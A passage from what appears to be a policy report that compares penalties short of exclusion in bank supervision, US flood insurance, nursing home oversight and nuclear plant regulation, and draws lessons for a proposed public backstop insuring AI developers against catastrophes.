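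Supporters of the change also cite SVB. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), on this rule and related proposals, quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, giving their main justification. She said that supervisors had failed to identify, understand and act on the material risks behind the 2023 failures.

SVB's record gives this argument some support, since most of its findings were not about liquidity or risk management. Examiners who write fewer findings may pursue the important ones harder. But 15 findings concerned those subjects, and SVB still failed without a finalized enforcement action. The agencies argue that the new standard would have allowed a finding in 2022 about SVB's vulnerability to rising interest rates. Even if they are right, another finding would have helped only if supervisors had enforced it, and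 the rule sets no deadline for turning findings into orders. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank's failure, though it considers such delay unlikely.

The rule does not cover banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, which included SVB. The Federal Reserve adopted a similar policy in September 2026. Its staff may now take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if they believe the practice creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the organization's financial condition.

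### Rare disasters and the test of likely harm

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had opposed the rule since it was a proposal. In a February 2026 letter, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC* (2026), she and four other senators argued that examiners should not have to wait until harm is likely, and that the proposal did not explain how to judge whether harm is material. They added that Congress wrote explicit tests of likelihood and size into other powers in the same section of the law, which suggests that it left them out here on purpose.

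On October 23 Warren asked all three agencies to rescind their new policies, this time because of cyberattacks. She argued that the chance of a successful attack is hard to quantify, especially while AI is changing the threat so quickly (Bracken, 2026, *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*). An examiner might therefore see a dangerous weakness but be unable to show that harm was likely or that its probability was abnormal. The Federal Reserve confirmed receiving her letter but did not comment further.

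The OCC and FDIC had partly answered this in their rule. A cybersecurity weakness can count as an unsafe practice, depending on how severe and how likely the financial harm is. They cite outdated operating systems and poor software patching as faults that other controls may not make up for. But they also rejected the objection that a "likely" test would prevent action against improbable disasters with very large costs.

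An AI backstop would exist mainly to cover unlikely but very costly disasters. Suppose an untested model from Larkfield, the invented developer, has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, far more than most safety tests would cost. But because the disaster is unlikely, an official bound by the banking agencies' definition could not call the release unsafe because of that risk.

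The rule's treatment of lawbreaking offers a way around the problem, because an actual violation of a banking law can support a formal finding without any forecast of financial harm. The agencies intend to use this power only for substantive violations. If the conditions of cover required the safety test, skipping it could likewise trigger a penalty without anyone first estimating the chance of a disaster. Officials would still need to use their judgment when a developer did something dangerous that no condition addressed.

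## Flood insurance and nursing homes: penalties short of exclusion in two public programmes

Bank supervisors can close a bank without cutting off its insured depositors, because the FDIC or another bank takes over their accounts. The American flood insurance and nursing home programmes have no such substitute. Every household in a town loses its flood cover if the government stops selling insurance there, and frail residents usually have to move if the government stops paying their nursing home. Since the 1980s, officials in both programmes have been able to choose milder penalties instead of exclusion.

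### Probation for communities that break flood rules

The National Flood Insurance Program sells insurance only in communities, usually towns or counties, that control building on land likely to flood. A community must require permits for building in the high-risk area and make sure that the lowest floor of each new home there is at or above the height a major flood would reach. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme, which has 4.57 million policies in 22,745 communities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*. Like an AI backstop, the programme offers public cover in return for safety duties, but a local government accepts the duties and its residents buy the cover.

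In the programme's early years, officials suspended offending communities with little warning, which angered members of Congress. This was one reason FEMA created a milder first step, probation, in the mid-1980s, according to *An Evaluation of Compliance with the National Flood Insurance Program Part A* (Monday, Grill and colleagues, 2006), a study the agency commissioned. *Suspension of community eligibility*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the current procedure.

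1. FEMA gives the community 90 days' written notice and lists the faults it must correct. It also warns every policyholder and informs the local press.
2. If the community has not corrected the faults as far as possible by the end of the 90 days, probation begins. Residents can still buy and renew insurance, but FEMA adds $50 to the price of each policy.
3. If the community then misses FEMA's deadlines for correcting the faults, it has 30 days to argue against suspension. FEMA must also give 30 days' notice before a suspension starts.

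According to FEMA's *Surcharge (Insurance)*, the surcharge always runs for a full year, even if the community complies sooner. If probation lasts a year and a day, policyholders owe a second full year's charge. FEMA can also keep a community on probation for up to a year after it has corrected everything.

Suspension is far harsher, because nobody in the community can buy or renew a policy. Federal agencies also stop insuring mortgages in the flood area and, after a flood, cannot pay to repair buildings there that could have been insured. Homes become hard to sell because most buyers need a mortgage.

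### How often FEMA punishes a community

By October 2003, FEMA had formally threatened 104 communities with probation. Fifty-five corrected their faults in time. FEMA put the other 49 on probation, and 40 of those later returned to good standing. It had suspended only 10 communities for failing to enforce the rules. The New York Times reported in *Cities Widely Ignore Federal Flood Protection Rules, With Few Penalties* (2020) that sixteen years later the totals had reached just 77 probations and 12 suspensions. In June 2025, FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Community Status and Public Notification* listed six communities on probation and one under suspension.

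The threat of probation appears effective, since more than half the communities that received a letter complied before the surcharge began. But FEMA chose which communities to threaten, and it may have picked those it expected to respond. A community could also leave probation without solving the problem. FEMA ended a ten-year probation for Shickshinny, Pennsylvania, in 2002, when the borough approached the owners of six unlawful homes about altering them, but three years later none had been altered.

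A more serious weakness is that FEMA rarely uses probation. Monday and colleagues estimate that about 250 communities a year were candidates for a probation letter, because problems from an inspection appeared to have been open for more than two years. Over 20 years that would be 5,000 candidates, of which FEMA threatened about 2 percent. The estimate is rough. It may count some communities more than once, and GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020) found that FEMA did not know whether old cases were open because of unresolved faults or poor record-keeping. But even if the true number of candidates were a tenth as large, FEMA would have threatened about a fifth of them, whereas the earlier example of deterrence assumed that officials would impose a surcharge after 90 percent of the breaches they discovered.

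FEMA held back partly because probation can lead to suspension. Regional officials hesitated to send the first letter because they might later have to recommend suspension, and they were not sure headquarters would support them. A mild penalty can therefore be hard to use if officials see it as a commitment to a severe one. Roy Wright, who ran the programme until 2018, told the New York Times that people were reluctant to take insurance away from a whole community when perhaps 1 percent of its members had broken the rules.

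The people who enforce the rules spend most of their time helping communities follow them, and they find it awkward to switch from advising to enforcing. Some reportedly delayed cases because they expected to change jobs before anyone had to make an unpopular decision. FEMA's regional directors are political appointees, and state officials described pressure from members of Congress.

FEMA also discovers too few violations. It audited 610 communities in 2019, fewer than 3 percent of the total, down from about 1,500 a year in the early 1990s. In Texas, 31 percent of the communities it considered high-risk received no inspection visit between January 2008 and July 2019.

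FEMA's guidance also set no date by which an uncorrected fault must lead to a penalty. Monday and colleagues had suggested making the probation letter automatic after about two years. By September 2024, FEMA had told GAO that a new system moved unresolved cases towards probation or suspension. The short list of June 2025 suggests that few cases had reached either stage.

### Suspension where little is at stake

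FEMA has found suspension easiest to use where it has the least effect. The communities still under suspension in 2003 tended to have little new building and few or no insurance policies, so they lost almost nothing by staying out. Six of the 10 suspended communities had rejoined, after absences of up to 12 years.

Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, was a harder case. FEMA found more than 30 unlawful buildings there and put the island on probation in 1992. The regional office recommended suspension several years later, but headquarters refused. Headquarters agreed to a suspension in 1997, but a typhoon struck a few days before it was due to start. FEMA called it off because removing disaster protection from people who had just suffered a disaster would have looked heartless. Guam later failed to complete the repairs it had promised, and in 2004 headquarters was still considering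 a third recommendation to suspend it.

An AI backstop could face the same difficulty if Larkfield, the invented developer, caused an accident just before its exclusion was due to begin.

Probation makes suspension easier to defend. A FEMA official told interviewers for the 2006 study that communities that had gone through probation and still refused to comply "got little sympathy" from their representatives in Congress. But FEMA added only two suspensions between 2003 and 2019, so any effect on its willingness to exclude communities was small.

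### Policyholders pay for their officials' mistakes

Policyholders pay the $50 surcharge, while the officials who neglected the building rules pay nothing unless they hold a policy themselves. FEMA tells policyholders that they are paying "because of actions by their community", in the hope that they will press local officials to comply. A family in a house that meets the rules pays the same $50 as a neighbour whose house is too low, though FEMA points out that the neighbour already pays a higher premium for the extra risk. Residents without insurance can vote out the officials but do not pay the surcharge.

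The total surcharge for a community would be tiny. When Monday and colleagues wrote, about half the communities in the programme had fewer than 10 policies, so the policyholders in each would together pay less than $500 a year. Guam's 233 policyholders would together pay $11,650.

Breaking the rules can save residents much more than the surcharge costs them. After floods in 2016, owners in Livingston Parish, Louisiana, rebuilt more than 3,000 homes at their old, unsafe height. The insurance programme offers up to $30,000 towards rebuilding a badly damaged property to the current standard, which suggests how expensive the work can be. A homeowner would have to pay the surcharge for 600 years to reach that sum. Many voters there may be grateful to officials who ignore the rule.

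The surcharge has also become much smaller relative to premiums. The $50 charge that FEMA first proposed in 1985 equalled nearly a quarter of the average premium. The agency started with $25 and raised it to $50 in 1992, where it has stayed. The average policy now costs about $1,000, so the surcharge is only about 5 percent of the premium.

FEMA worried that a larger charge would lead people to drop their insurance. That concern is more serious now that the number of policies has fallen by roughly 500,000 in five years. Price increases are a major cause, according to an Associated Press report, *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026). A penalty that drove people out of the programme would do some of the same damage as exclusion.

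Yet a small surcharge sometimes comes before a large response. FEMA warned Kirkland, Illinois, for more than 20 years about houses on filled-in marshland before putting the village on probation in 2016. Kirkland then spent $600,000 restoring wetlands, probably because it feared suspension or bad publicity more than the $50 surcharge. Even so, Kirkland was on FEMA's probation list in June 2025.

Fort Myers Beach, a Florida town that Hurricane Ian damaged in 2022, faced a larger penalty. WGCU (2024), a local public broadcaster, reported that in July 2024 FEMA gave the town and four neighbouring communities 121 days to correct their faults. The other four avoided probation, but FEMA (2024) put Fort Myers Beach on probation from November 18 and withdrew its 25 percent premium discount from the following April. The discount came from a separate scheme that rewards communities for doing more than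 the minimum. On a policy with a full price of $2,000, losing it would cost $500 a year, ten times the probation surcharge.

By late April 2025 the town had completed the five actions FEMA required, according to the Town of Fort Myers Beach's *FMBeach Newsletter* (2025). Fort Myers Beach Talk's *Fort Myers Beach to regain National Flood Insurance Program discount* (2025) reported that the surcharge still ran until November and that most owners were due to get their discount back only in April 2026. Losing the discount may have sped up the repairs, but one town's experience is not enough to separate its effect from those of the surcharge, the publicity and the threat of suspension. The case does show that FEMA will sometimes take away a valuable benefit while leaving the basic cover in place.

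### New penalties for nursing homes in 1987

Medicare and Medicaid together pay for most nursing home residents. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid covers people with low incomes. State inspectors visit each home about once a year. If they find serious faults, the state or the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decides on a penalty.

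Before 1987, the government could do little to a bad nursing home except end its payments or, in some cases from 1980, refuse to pay for new residents. Ending all payments can force a home to close, and moving is hard on people who may have dementia or need constant care, so officials were slow to do it. Congress responded in 1987 with a wider set of penalties, which the table compares with ending all payments.

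| Penalty | How it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The home pays for each day or each instance of a violation | The owners, and residents if the home spends less on care |
| Refusal of payment for new admissions | The programmes keep paying for current residents but not for new ones | The owners, and people who need a place nearby |
| Temporary management | An outside manager runs the home and can replace staff and spend its money on repairs | The owners and managers |
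| Directed correction plan | Officials tell the home what to fix and by when | The owners |
| Ending participation | Medicare and Medicaid stop paying, normally after up to 30 days in which current residents can move | The owners and all the residents on those programmes |

Refusing to pay for new admissions reduces the home's income as residents leave and it cannot replace them, but current residents do not have to move. Temporary management goes further. Like receivership for a bank, it takes control away from the people who let the home deteriorate.

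Congress also set two deadlines, both counted from the inspection that found the home out of compliance. After three months, CMS must refuse payment for new admissions. After six months, it must end the home's participation. If the faults put residents in immediate danger, the authorities must end participation within 23 days or appoint a temporary manager to remove the danger.

These dates resemble the deadlines in prompt corrective action, but a mandatory rule did not by itself make exclusion credible, because officials did not always follow it. In 2006 the health department's inspector general reported that CMS had often failed to end participation when the law required it. Some states had referred cases too late, and some CMS staff were reluctant to use such a severe penalty.

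### Homes that repeatedly harmed residents

In 1998 and 1999, GAO found that officials often withdrew penalties before they took effect, because homes corrected their faults during a grace period. CMS then began to require immediate penalties for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. To find out whether this worked, GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) followed 63 homes with a history of harming residents, across four states, from fiscal year 2000 to 2005.

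Almost half of the 63 homes continued to move in and out of compliance, and 19 did so at least four times. They corrected their faults long enough to satisfy inspectors, then breached the rules again. CMS imposed fewer penalties on the 63 homes over the period, but GAO could not tell whether care had improved or inspectors had missed more faults.

GAO's study shows that the new penalties failed to produce lasting compliance in many of the homes that most needed them. But GAO picked homes with bad records and had no comparison group of similar homes that were not penalised, so the study cannot show how ordinary homes responded, or how much worse these 63 homes would have been if CMS had done nothing.

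The way CMS used the penalties may explain much of this. The median fine was between $350 and $500 a day, although the law allowed up to $3,000 for violations that did not put residents in immediate danger. For a home with 100 residents that receives $200 a day for each, a $500 fine would take 2.5 percent of daily revenue, while a $3,000 fine would take 15 percent. Homes also did not have to pay until they had used up their appeals, which could take years. *Oversight of Nursing Homes Is Criticized* (2007), a news report on the study, quotes GAO's view that some fines had "no more effect than a slap on the wrist".

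CMS could refuse to pay for new admissions after as little as 15 days' notice. More than half the time, it chose the version of this penalty that gave the home three months to correct its faults, the longest delay Congress permitted. GAO found no record of any penalty in almost a quarter of the cases that qualified for an immediate one.

CMS rarely expelled a nursing home. Officials said that patients might lose access to care if federal support ended abruptly, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Investigative Report Questions Five-Star Rating System for Nursing Homes*. Congress had created the milder penalties to address this concern, and CMS used them more readily than expulsion.

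Congress later dealt with one of these faults in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which lets CMS collect a fine and hold the money while the home appeals. Inflation adjustments have also more than doubled the top fine for the most dangerous violations, once $10,000 a day.

Enforcement against lesser faults remained weak. GAO reported in 2020 that inspectors had cited 82 percent of homes for poor infection control at least once between 2013 and 2017. They classed nearly all these faults as not severe, and CMS carried out a penalty for only about 1 percent of that group. Nobody knows how many infections stricter enforcement would have prevented when COVID-19 later reached the homes, but officials who grade faults by the harm already done tend to treat a weakness as minor until it causes harm in a rare disaster.

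### Complying just long enough

The three-month and six-month deadlines apply to one continuous period of non-compliance. Suppose a nursing home fails its inspection every March and passes a return visit 80 days later. Over five years, it spends at least 400 days out of compliance without reaching the date on which CMS must refuse payment for new admissions. CMS could penalise the home earlier, but the accumulated days do not require it to.

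The law partly protects against this. If a home provides substandard care at three consecutive regular inspections, CMS must refuse payment for new admissions and the state must monitor the home. But Elm Court could avoid that rule if its faults were not serious enough to count as substandard care, or if it did better at every third inspection.

CMS also puts a small number of the worst homes into a special programme with more frequent inspections and faster penalties. A home can leave once it shows sustained improvement. In 2017, Kaiser Health News examined 528 homes that had left this programme before 2014 and were still open. Slightly more than half had harmed patients or put them in serious danger within the previous three years, so for many homes the improvement did not last. Closer inspection may still have helped, because Kaiser Health News did not compare these homes with equally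 bad ones outside the programme.

Prompt corrective action deals with this problem better in one respect, because a parent company's guarantee ends only after the bank has kept enough capital for four quarters in a row. A comparable rule for Elm Court would keep a penalty in force until the home had passed several unannounced inspections. The authority could also penalise repeat offenders more heavily, as American air pollution rules do.

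The full-year flood surcharge is simpler, but it weakens the incentive to correct faults quickly. Fort Myers Beach met FEMA's demands in about five months, but its policyholders paid the surcharge for the whole year. A better rule might reduce the surcharge as soon as a community complies and restore it in full if it relapses.

### Where an AI developer differs

Larkfield would pay for its own cover, so a surcharge for breaking the conditions would come out of its own money. The government would not have to rely on angry voters to press for compliance. Larkfield might recover some of the cost by raising its prices, especially if customers had few alternatives, but it would still have more reason to comply than an official who pays nothing.

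A backstop would also cover far fewer parties, perhaps five or ten leading developers. FEMA cannot often inspect each of the 22,000 communities in the flood programme, and the United States has about 15,000 nursing homes. The backstop's inspectors could work with each developer all year, which should make breaches easier to find. But each penalty would attract more lobbying than a penalty on one village or nursing home.

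Refusing payment for new admissions would probably hurt a nursing home more than a ban on new customers would hurt Larkfield. Existing residents would keep their beds and existing customers would keep their service, but residents die, recover or move, so the home's income would soon fall. Larkfield's customers might stay for years and use its model more every month.

Grace periods would fail more badly in AI than in these two programmes. If a house is too low, a town can still raise it before the next flood. Communities that left probation had spent an average of 27 months on it, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. If Larkfield had three months to correct its breach, it could release an untested model, profit from it for 80 days and then replace it with a tested one. Like Elm Court, it would be back in compliance before the deadline, but the public would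 already have borne the risk. The first penalty for breaching a duty to test before release would therefore have to apply from the day of the breach, even if Larkfield later ran the test.

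## Nuclear plants: closer inspection, shutdown and insurance priced by safety ratings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, tries to act on faults before they cause an accident. Since 2000 it has graded each serious fault mainly by how much it raised the risk of an accident, and it inspects a plant more closely as the grades get worse. As a last resort, it orders the plant to shut down. Even after a shutdown order, the insurance that would pay the public after an accident stays in force.

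### How the NRC grades a fault

At least two NRC inspectors work at each plant, and specialists visit. The agency rates each significant fault they find as Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). For faults in safety equipment, the colour usually depends on how much the fault increased the chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of one in a million over a year, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000.

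Suppose an emergency generator fails, which raises the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000 a year while it is out of action. If the operator takes a tenth of a year to notice, the fault has added 5 in a million to the chance of core damage and is graded White. If the operator takes a full year, it has added 5 in 100,000 and is graded Yellow. The grade is the same even if the plant never needed the generator.

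Operators also report performance indicators every quarter. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, puts the number at nearly two dozen in *Reactor Performance* (2024). One indicator tracks sudden unplanned shutdowns and turns White when a reactor has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation.

The NRC's colour ratings can change while a plant is still running normally and nobody has been hurt, whereas capital falls late in a bank's decline. Officials can also use the ratings to act on the risk of a very unlikely disaster, which is difficult under the banking agencies' 2026 definition of an unsafe practice.

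However, the calculation depends on decades of data about how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody could calculate as confidently how much Larkfield, the invented AI developer, raised the risk of disaster by skipping its safety test. An AI backstop would therefore probably have to set a grade in advance for each kind of breach.

### The Action Matrix

The colours determine which of five columns a plant occupies in a table called the Action Matrix. The version below comes from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since May.

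| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White faults that the operator found itself | Carries out normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | Adds an inspection of the operator's explanation and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Adds a wider inspection, and a senior regional official meets the plant's managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Inspects the whole operation, including its attitude to safety, and considers orders up to a shutdown |
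| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the operator to protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

The middle columns contain no automatic fine, though the NRC can impose fines under separate rules. Closer inspection still costs the operator money, because the NRC bills plants for its inspectors' time.

Nuclear plants would find it harder than those nursing homes did to get by with complying just long enough to satisfy inspectors. A fault counts against a plant until the operator passes the extra inspection, even if the operator is appealing against the grade. To leave Column 4, a plant must also carry out a list of promised improvements, and the NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for another two years. Regional officials who want to depart from the table need approval from the agency's most senior staff member, who must inform the commissioners, so leniency takes effort and is recorded,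 as in prompt corrective action.

The harshest steps still depend on the NRC's judgment. In Column 4, the NRC must send the operator a letter recording the operator's promises, but it only has to consider issuing formal orders. The NRC has no numerical threshold for placing a plant in Column 5, and it does not appear to have placed any reactor there since the system began. In the annual assessments that the NRC (2026) published in March, 90 of the 95 reactors were in Column 1 and the other five were in Column 2.

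### Pilgrim, 2013 to 2019

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts shows how a reactor can move through the columns. In 2013, storms caused electrical problems that forced it to shut down unexpectedly, and operator error and failed equipment made the problems worse. Two indicators turned White. Pilgrim went to Column 2 and then to Column 3, because the rules at the time treated two White results in the same area of safety as equal to one Yellow.

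Inspectors returned in late 2014 and found that the owner, Entergy, had not dealt properly with the causes. Another storm shut the plant down in January 2015. That September the NRC issued a White finding over a faulty safety valve. Because the earlier problems had gone unresolved for so long, the finding put Pilgrim in Column 4, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Years of issues at Pilgrim nuclear plant* describes as one step above an ordered shutdown.

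A month later Entergy announced that it would close Pilgrim by June 2019. It blamed low electricity prices as well as the cost of improvements, so the NRC's pressure was at most part of the reason. The NRC kept the plant in Column 4 for about three and a half years but allowed it to operate throughout. The plant returned to Column 1 in March 2019, less than three months before it closed.

Long stays like this were common in the system's early years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, calculated that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous decade in the poorer columns. It concluded that the NRC was too slow to get repairs made. The figures cannot show how those reactors would have performed with less inspection.

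### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC staff responded in June with *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). The commissioners approved two important changes to the Action Matrix in January 2026.

First, a White fault no longer counts if the operator found it. The staff thought this would encourage operators to look for problems, and estimated that about 20 percent of past White findings might have qualified. An AI backstop could offer similar credit to a developer that discovers and reports an accidental breach. Larkfield skipped its test deliberately, and credit for confessing would only reduce the penalty for doing that.

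The second change is that White results alone no longer move a plant into Column 3, however many it has. Previously, three in one area were enough. The staff pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015, so the change was unlikely to hide a decline in safety. But Pilgrim reached Column 4 in 2015 without any Yellow results. Under the present rules, the same results would have left it in Column 2 unless the NRC approved an exception.

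In March 2026 the commissioners also approved large cuts to routine inspection. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a typical two-reactor site received 2,012 hours a year. A 38 percent cut would leave about 1,250. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners decided that once every three years was enough. That averages 58 hours a year, down from 280.

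The staff had evidence that plants had become safer. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent, and sudden shutdowns fell by about half. Findings worse than Green also became much rarer, though partly because the NRC changed some security thresholds. Plants had this record under the heavier inspections, so it cannot show how they will perform under lighter ones. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners told staff to review the combined effect of the changes and said they could restore inspections if safety declined significantly.

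More changes may follow. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

### A fault that the indicators missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water.

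Davis-Besse's results had all been Green. The indicators counted events such as shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, and none measured corrosion of the lid. Inspectors could have caught the problem, but they did not follow up on signs of leaking acid.

In 2001 the NRC warned that reactors of this type might have cracks in the lid, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. Officials hesitated to impose a severe penalty when it would have been most useful.

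The NRC was much firmer once the plant had stopped. It graded the fault Red and did not allow a restart until March 2004. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million, more than 100 times the NRC's later fine of $5.45 million. Refusing permission to restart is easier than ordering a working plant to stop, because customers have already found other electricity. Similarly, officials might find it easier to block Larkfield's next model than to withdraw one that hospitals already use.

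In 2006 the NRC added reviews of safety culture, meaning how seriously an organization takes safety, to the Action Matrix. The agency also looks for patterns in the causes of minor faults, such as poor decisions by staff. Its manual now requires at least 20 findings related to human performance before the agency identifies such a pattern. Under new screening rules, inspectors will record fewer minor findings, so that threshold will be harder to reach. The commissioners have asked staff to reconsider the threshold.

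### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

The NRC has ordered a shutdown over conduct alone. In March 1987 it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. Within days it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down both working reactors, although there had been no accident. Neither reactor restarted until 1989.

This happened before the Action Matrix existed, but none of the current indicators would measure whether operators were awake. The NRC acted on a report from an informant. An AI backstop would also need a way for employees to report a skipped test.

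The threat of exclusion looks more credible in the Peach Bottom case than it did in flood insurance or nursing homes. The misconduct was easy to explain to the public, and other power stations could supply the plant's customers, though at a higher cost. Larkfield's breach would be harder to explain, and some of its customers could not switch quickly.

### Peer reviews and the industry's own insurer

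The nuclear industry also inspects itself. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body. INPO rates each plant about every two years, after a visit by a team that includes experienced staff from other companies.

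INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential, but company executives learn how their plants compare. INPO can also put pressure on a company's board. In January 1988, while Peach Bottom was shut, INPO's president sent Philadelphia Electric a letter that severely criticised its management. Within months, the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early, an effect that a fine paid by shareholders might not have had.

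Insurance gives INPO further influence. The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells this cover, so an operator that lost it would struggle to keep its licence. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer, argues that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

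According to accounts of the industry, NEIL also uses INPO's evaluations when deciding on coverage and charges less for plants with better ratings. Neither the ratings nor the pricing formula is public, so outsiders cannot check how much a bad rating costs or whether the discount makes plants safer.

Some of NEIL's prices are public because operators have filed their policies with the NRC. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) shows that the South Texas Project, a plant with two large reactors, paid $1,323,600 for a year of basic cover. The plant could produce about 60,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, worth $1.8 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. Even if a bad rating had doubled the premium, the increase would have been less than the value of one day's output. Managers probably care far more about the risk of losing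 cover or of a long shutdown.

NEIL's members also have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. If claims exhaust its funds, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. Members must have a good credit rating or provide collateral, which makes them more likely to be able to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a similar mutual insurer for leading AI developers.

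Peer review can fail too. INPO's visits to Davis-Besse did not prevent the corrosion. INPO also depends on competitors sharing information about their faults, which is easier for power companies that serve different regions than for AI developers racing to release similar products.

### Paying victims whoever is at fault

NEIL insures the operator's own plant, so a dispute over its premiums does not put the public's compensation at risk. That compensation comes from separate insurance under the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that several AI proposals copy. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

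| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | All participating reactor operators, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Extra charge | The same operators, if the first two layers may not be enough | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Anything above | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

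The second layer is now larger than the roughly $13 billion in older estimates. The operators' payments also reduce the judgment-proof problem, because victims can draw on far more than the assets of the company that caused the accident.

The insurers cannot refuse to pay a victim on the grounds that the operator broke a safety rule. For the worst accidents, which the law calls extraordinary nuclear occurrences, operators and insurers must also give up several legal defences, including the argument that the operator was not at fault. Victims would still have to show that the accident harmed them. The NRC has never declared such an occurrence, so nobody has tested this part of the law.

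The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, but insurers still paid. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. The government's penalties against the operator did not reduce what the insurers owed the public. The NRC fined the company $155,000, and in 1984 it pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests done before the accident.

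A shutdown order works the same way. The reactor stops producing electricity, but the operator must keep its insurance because the fuel on the site is still dangerous. San Onofre Unit 1 in California stopped operating in 1992 and still belongs to the second layer of insurance.

One weakness of this layer is that careless and careful operators owe the same amount, up to $158 million per reactor, no matter who caused the accident. The penalty for carelessness has to come from fines, higher premiums, lost revenue and damage to the operator's own plant.

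If an AI backstop followed this model, the government could stop Larkfield from selling its untested model and still pay the people the model had harmed. But separating penalties from compensation protects victims only up to the amount that somebody has promised to pay. Price-Anderson's layers total a little over $16 billion. If a reactor accident caused $50 billion of damage, victims would have to rely on Congress for nearly $34 billion, almost as much as the $35 billion that Larkfield's victims lost when the government excluded it.

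## Proposals for a public AI backstop and how a breach would be detected

People who propose a public AI backstop have focused mostly on who should pay for a disaster, and less on what to do when a developer takes the cover and breaks the conditions. A bank supervisor can look up what the law requires when a bank's capital ratio falls below 8 percent. An AI authority would need a similar list of penalties and something to measure in place of capital.

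### Penalties in the main proposals

Trout's 2024 plan for compulsory government cover contains some specific penalties, but these protect the method of setting fees. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If the group predicted that 20 percent of respondents would call a disaster likely and 30 percent did, those 30 percent would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents then do best by answering honestly, as long as they believe most others will too.

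A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests that the government could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. He would fine developers heavily for colluding over their answers, and bar a developer from training a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) unless it had taken part in the latest survey. But he proposes no surcharge, suspension or expulsion for unsafe conduct, such as missing a safety test.

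Under this plan, careless developers are supposed to pay more because experts rate them as riskier. Larkfield, the invented developer that skipped a test, would pay nothing extra until the next survey, perhaps a year later, and then only when it trained another model. Its staff would be most likely to know about the missing test, but the government might ignore their survey answers. Trout prefers the survey to relying heavily on inspections because it should be cheaper, but with few inspections the breach could easily go unnoticed.

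Stetler's three-layer scheme uses "adaptive eligibility criteria", which officials could presumably tighten as the technology changes. But an eligibility rule only determines which developers qualify, so without milder penalties, officials would still have to choose between excluding a developer and doing nothing, as they had to with Larkfield.

In the July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout and colleagues suggest security and transparency requirements for developers but name no penalty for failing to meet them. However, they describe their discussion of catastrophes as preliminary.

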